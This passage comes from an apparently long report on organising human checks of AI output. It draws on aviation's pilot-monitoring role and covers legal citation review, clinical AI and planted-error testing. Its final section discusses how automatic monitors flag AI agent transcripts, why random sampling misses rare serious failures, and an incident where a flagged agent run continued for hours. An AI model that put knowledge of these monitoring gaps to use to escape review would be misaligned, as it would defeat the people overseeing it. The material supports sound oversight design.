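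Another lawyer replied in the comments that conventional research leads to real cases, whereas someone checking AI output may waste time looking for a case that does not exist. Looking up a case is usually quick, but if the case is fake, the lawyer has to find another authority or rewrite the argument. Neither side measured the time involved.

The paradox is weakest for tasks in which checking takes much less time than producing the work. A lawyer might take 20 minutes to find a clause in a long contract but two minutes to confirm one that the AI has quoted. If an AI tool suggests ten arguments, a lawyer can discard the bad ones without researching them. The paradox is strongest for the 160 negative answers, and for a brief that may have left out an important case, because a full check means redoing the work. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly describes the burden of verification as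 light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work.

Software can reduce some of the work of checking. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) proposes showing reviewers which facts a summary has left out and which of its claims lack support in the testimony. The best automatic citation checker that Liu and colleagues tested found 84.4% of the planted errors, but its scores imply that roughly six in ten of the citations it flagged were sound. It caught only 52.8% of wrong page references. A lawyer could use it to decide what to read first, but would still have to open the cases it passed.

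How a lawyer charges also affects who pays for checking. A client billed by the hour pays for it and may question the bill. A lawyer working for a fixed fee loses money on every extra hour of checking, and so has a reason to check a smaller sample.

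## Proposals for a monitoring role in AI-assisted work

Bar guidance tells lawyers to check AI output but says little about how to organise the checking. Airlines have decades of experience in organising checks, and several groups of researchers want people who work with AI to learn from that experience. Most of these groups draw on aviation's lessons about automation, such as the need to practise without it, and pay less attention to the pilot monitoring role.

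### Proposals that draw on aviation

In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz draw four warnings from aviation: people are poor at watching automation, struggle to take over when it fails, lose skills they no longer use, and trust it too much. Both work at Microsoft, which sells AI assistants under the name Copilot. They want the AI to have a "well-defined supporting role", with a person making the critical decisions. They advise designers to limit how much a system does before a person steps in, make the system show how uncertain it is, and show new users examples of both right and wrong output.

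"Pilot monitoring" is a job that captains also do, not a rank like "co-pilot". Similarly, a lawyer who checks an AI-written brief is in command while doing the monitoring pilot's job, but calling the AI a co-pilot doesn't give the lawyer the time or the script to do it.

Doctors and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department make a more detailed proposal for medicine. Ong, Merle and colleagues, in *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026), make five recommendations:

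1. Measure how well clinicians perform without AI, and consider requiring a minimum amount of unaided practice.
2. Teach trainees to reason independently before giving them AI tools.
3. Define the minimum digital skills that clinicians need to use AI.
4. Run regular simulations in which the AI fails, and sometimes take it away without notice.
5. Teach clinicians enough about how a tool works to know when to stop relying on it.

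The first recommendation responds to evidence that skills fade. Ong and colleagues cite a study of doctors who regularly used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate was 6 percentage points lower than before they started using it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall. The fifth recommendation is based on a rule that pilots follow, which is to reduce the level of automation step by step when they no longer understand what the automation is doing.

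Ong and colleagues don't offer aviation as a blueprint. Patients vary more than aircraft do, and healthcare lacks aviation's well-funded central safety bodies.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who supervise agents get less practice at the work itself and become worse at spotting mistakes in it. Training could then reinforce the problem. A tired reviewer approves a confident, easily skimmed summary, the developer counts the approval as a success, and the system learns to write more summaries like it. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

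Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen remedies. Developers could ask users to record their own view first, or group related actions for review. Employers could plant known errors, schedule breaks, rotate staff and choose reviewers who gain nothing from an approval. Mitchell and colleagues draw most of these remedies from earlier research and have not tested them together. They also warn that tracking reviewers' speed and overrides is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance.

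### Comparing the cockpit with AI review

| Element | In the cockpit | In AI review | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named role | One pilot flies and the other monitors | The employer names who checks each output | Yes |
| Deviation limit | "1-dot high" | One invented case, or a payment above a set sum | Yes, where someone can define the error in advance |
| Scripted checks | Callouts and checklists | Fixed steps for each citation or command | Yes |
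| Stop authority | Take control and go around | Refuse to file, or pause the agent | Yes, if the harm is not already done |
| A peer who answers | The other pilot replies and corrects the path | The AI replies, but may repeat the error | Only if a person answers for the draft |
| Independent instruments | Each pilot has an altimeter that reads continuously | The reviewer looks up a database or ledger, item by item | Partly |
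| Recurrent training | Regular simulator sessions | Often a short course | Rarely |

An employer can easily adopt the first four elements by writing them into a procedure. Dissanayake and colleagues found that many programmers ran extra checks that could not have exposed the defect, a weakness that scripted checks would also address.

The peer is harder to replace. When Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real, it answered that they were. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of a tool for supervising several coding agents at once, notes that the comparison with managing people may not capture mutual accountability. An AI system has no licence to lose and will not remember being corrected. The reviewer should therefore address challenges to the person who used the tool, and that person should answer with a source.

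Aircraft automation also has limits that its makers have tested. Ong and colleagues give the example of automatic landing systems, which pilots may not use when the crosswind exceeds a certified maximum. A language model can give a confident wrong answer without any sign that it has gone beyond what it can do reliably. An employer would have to set its own limits, for instance by banning the use of a tool for a type of legal question on which the tool had failed a test.

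Simulator training takes a lot of time but is feasible. Ong and colleagues report that the EU requires 48 hours every three years, or 16 hours a year. At that rate, a firm with 20 lawyers would spend 320 hours a year on training. A firm could start smaller, with a few hours of practice on briefs with planted errors.

### Letting the AI monitor the person

When autopilots were new, some specialists asked whether computers should monitor pilots instead of the other way round. Sellen and Horvitz revive the idea for AI and note that spelling checkers already work this way, pointing out possible mistakes in what a person writes.

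This arrangement keeps the person's skills in use and gives the tiring job to a machine that doesn't get bored. A lawyer could write the brief and have an AI system look for misquotations and missing cases. If the system missed an error, the lawyer would be no worse off than without the system, unless they had checked less carefully because they expected it to catch mistakes. Pilots seem to do something similar when they wait for the altitude chime. The lawyer would also lose most of the time that AI saves on drafting.

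*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests AI agents on some of the monitoring pilot's work in emergencies, including diagnosing faults and carrying out procedures. The pilot flying gives an instruction at the start and then takes no further part, so the agents never have to challenge a pilot who is making a mistake, which is the hardest part of the job for people.

Pilots' associations want firm limits on any monitoring role. ECA and IFALPA's *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* calls for AI systems that offer pilots options, explain how they chose them and never impose one. The associations argue that pilots must keep a matching degree of control as long as they are accountable for the outcome. This would help prevent the pilot from becoming a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for failures they had little control over.

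### Evidence on measures for a written duty

#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Wrong advice can badly mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

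An obvious remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), which Horvitz co-wrote, reports a randomised trial in which 70 doctors worked through difficult diagnostic cases. Some saw the AI's opinion at the start, while others recorded their own before consulting it.

| Measure | AI first | Doctor first |
|---|---|---|
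| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

Neither difference was statistically significant. But the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Deciding before seeing the AI's opinion therefore brought no overall benefit and may have worsened the most practical decisions. The doctor-first group averaged 75% before consulting the AI, so the advice itself helped.

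The AI scored at least as well alone as either group did with its help, so following it was usually a good policy. The trial does not show whether deciding first protects people when the AI is wrong, which is what matters for a review duty. Transcripts also suggested that the doctor's answers influenced the AI's second opinion, even though it was instructed to work independently, so a reviewer who wants an independent view should withhold their own from the AI.

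Having clinicians decide before they see the AI's result improves the record. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. An auditor can then count how often clinicians abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's result, which final decisions alone would not show.

#### Prompts that force reasoning

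Software can show reviewers a question before letting them approve AI output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompts.

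People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who answered the "what if" questions, but they did not do significantly better than people with no prompts. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of a correct judgement were 55% lower with the assumptions prompt than with no prompt. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents that prompt as the most effective at reducing overreliance. The adjusted and unadjusted results conflict, so they give an employer little reason to add either prompt.

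Participants rated the two prompts together as the most helpful, but the combination did not significantly improve their accuracy, so a reviewer's approval of a measure is a poor guide to whether it works. In separate interviews, the prompts often led people to return to the source material, which some had barely looked at. A question such as "which sentence on the cited page supports this?" might therefore work better than a general request to think critically, because the reviewer has to open the case to answer it.

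Giving reviewers more information does not reliably help either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people using one version of an interface overrode 44% of the AI's wrong advice and 32% of its correct advice. With another version, they overrode 35% and 23%. Their ability to tell wrong advice from correct advice was very low with both versions (d′ of about 0.3 and 0.4). The two groups of results differed mainly in how willing people were to override the AI.

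#### Planted errors

In other fields, American regulators already require tests with planted errors. Besides the images of weapons projected into airport X-rays, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite the tests for medical laboratories. The laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but they do not. Pistillo and colleagues' employer, Apollo Research, has planted failures in real agent sessions to test the automatic reviewers of Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. They know of no comparable public test of the staff who check what these automatic reviewers flag.

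Planting errors in AI output measures how often reviewers catch them, but there is little evidence yet that it improves their catch rate. The best support for such an improvement is still Wolfe's experiment with brief retraining on frequent targets. Pistillo and colleagues also caution that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the measured catch rates are probably too high.

A test for human reviewers should also include deletions, such as a brief with its most damaging precedent removed. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. Seven errors went undetected by every system, and Litvak had created all seven by deleting information.

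To measure a catch rate of around 80% to within 10 percentage points, a firm would need about 60 planted errors. Checking them would take about 20 hours at 20 minutes per citation. Someone must also keep a list of the planted errors and confirm that none remains before filing. Planting the errors in practice briefs that nobody will file is safer.

#### Rotation and second reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving reviewers between tasks and sharing long sessions among several people, but they cite no experiment showing that rotation helps people catch AI errors. The closest evidence is from airport screeners, whose performance fell over time only when the workload was high. Rotation also requires each new reviewer to learn the context. It makes more sense for someone watching a fast stream of agent actions than for a lawyer checking one brief.

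The evidence for a separate second reviewer is stronger, but still indirect. In Litvak's test, the best AI system caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30, while all of them together caught 93. Pooling helped because the systems missed somewhat different errors, and it also helped Panko's groups of spreadsheet inspectors. Litvak did not count false alarms, which pooling would also have increased.

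A second reviewer adds little if neither reviewer opens the source. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which neither the lawyer who filed the citations nor the trial court noticed that the cited decisions did not exist. The court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated. The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches has the same weakness.

#### Automated citation checks

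Software is much better at detecting citations to the wrong case than citations to the wrong page. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real citations in court opinions and briefs, then gave the cited text to 14 AI model configurations and asked whether it supported the claim.

| Citation | Court opinions | Briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced with an unrelated case: caught | 95–100% | 93–100% |
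| Replaced with another case from the same document: caught | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Right case, wrong page: caught | 37–61% | 52–83% |
| Valid, but wrongly flagged | 4–44% | 5–52% |

When the models missed a wrong page, it was typically because the page discussed the right topic. Telling them to check that the cited page supported the claim helped, but it also produced more false alarms. One of the best configurations on briefs, Gemini 3.1 Pro, caught 83% of the wrong pages and flagged 12% of the valid citations. Larger models did not reliably do better.

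Verma supplied the text, but a firm's software would have to find it. The best checker that Liu and colleagues tested searched legal databases itself, taking an average of 15 steps per excerpt. It caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented holdings. It also found several genuine errors in briefs that lawyers had filed before AI drafting tools became common.

A sensible division of labour is for software to check names and quotations while a person reads the cited pages. The person should record their own finding before seeing the software's report, since a clean report might lead them to read less carefully.

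### A procedure for a brief with ten citations

Suppose an associate uses AI to draft a brief that cites ten cases. A second associate, who had no part in the drafting, is the checker, and a partner will sign it. Neither associate's bonus depends on filing quickly. The firm could write the duty as follows.

1. Before reading the draft, the checker searches for the controlling cases and lists them. This is the only step aimed at cases the AI left out.
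2. The drafter freezes the draft and lists each citation with its page, any quotation, and the proposition it supports.
3. The checker types all ten citations into a legal database and compares the case names, courts and dates. Links and summaries from the AI tool do not count.
4. If any case does not exist, the checker stops and returns the whole brief. The drafter finds a source for every citation again, and the checker restarts from the first.
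5. If all ten exist, the checker searches each decision for the quotation and confirms the page.
6. The checker reads enough of each decision to write down what it held, then compares this with the brief's claim. The checker also looks up whether a later court has overruled it.
7. The checker reports problems in a fixed form, such as "citation four, quotation not found". The drafter must reply with a correction or a page from the decision.
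8. The partner reads the record, reopens two cases at random and signs. Either the checker or the partner can stop the filing.

An invented case triggers a full recheck because it shows that the drafter did not open every source. Removing only the fakes already found is not enough, as *Lacey v. State Farm* showed. A wrong page number is a smaller error that the drafter can correct without restarting. The firm might also return the brief after a set number of smaller errors, such as three.

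The record should identify the version of the brief and have one line per citation. Each line should list the database, the page the checker opened, the checker's own statement of the holding, any problem, and how the drafter resolved it. Tick boxes would be quicker, but someone could fill them in without opening a case.

| Work (illustrative) | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Independent search for controlling cases | 40 |
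| Looking up all ten citations | 20 |
| Finding quotations and pages | 30 |
| Reading for the propositions | 120 |
| Checking later decisions and completing the record | 30 |
| Partner's review | 20 |
| Total | 260 |

The total is 4 hours and 20 minutes. These times are assumptions, and a long or technical decision could take an hour by itself.

The order of the steps saves time when something is wrong. A checker who looks up all ten citations first will find an invented case within 20 minutes, before spending hours reading the others. If the drafter then needs an hour to find sources again, the restart adds 80 minutes, including the repeated look-ups. If the checker instead finished each citation before starting the next, they would find a fake in tenth place only after about three hours of work and would have to repeat most of it.

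Like a cockpit crew's procedure, the procedure has named roles, scripts, limits and the authority to stop. It also gives the checker a human peer who can answer, because the checker challenges the drafter rather than the AI. A lawyer who works alone has no such peer. They could leave the draft overnight and then follow the same steps, which would still catch invented cases, but they would be more likely than a second person to repeat their own misreading of a decision.

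### High-volume agent work

This procedure does not scale to companies whose agents produce millions of outputs. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from Anthropic's figures that agents on the company's most-used internal platform generate 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, each a record of an agent's work. Automatic monitors flag about 100,000 of them, and people read about 50. At one minute per transcript, reading 50 million a week would take more than 20,000 full-time reviewers.

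Reading every flagged transcript would be more realistic. At ten minutes each, 100,000 flags would occupy about 420 people full-time. That would be expensive, and many flags are probably false alarms, but a large company could hire that many reviewers. The number of flagged transcripts that people read therefore depends partly on how much the company chooses to spend.

Smaller workloads can also be too large to review item by item. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to review 82 exam answers graded by an AI system, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades.

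Reviewers who target likely errors may never look where they don't expect any, so they also need a random sample. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking defects in randomly selected outputs, including whether a person had reviewed the output and when the defect was found. Random sampling works well for common errors. *Flow-by-Flow* cites AI-written clinical summaries with hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. A careful review of 300 cases would on average find about four hallucinations and ten omissions.

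Random sampling is a poor way to find rare, serious failures. If a reviewer finds no failures in 300 random transcripts, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%, which could still mean 500,000 failures among 50 million transcripts. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, reviewers would need to read about 3 million transcripts without finding a failure. Companies have to rely on automatic monitors for these cases, and can plant serious failures to find out how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers who back them up.

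The rule that one invented case triggers a full recheck also needs to change. Nobody can recheck 50 million transcripts, but a company could pause every agent doing the same kind of work and hold back everything those agents have produced since the last clean sample. Gaube and colleagues would call this systemic oversight. Pausing the work this way requires someone with the authority to stop profitable work over a single failure.

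That person also has to act quickly. In an incident at OpenAI that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A surge of flags would lengthen the delay. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear, although a company would presumably work faster in an emergency. An employer could set a deadline for the decision, as airlines do for stabilising a landing approach, and have the software pause the agent if nobody has decided by then.
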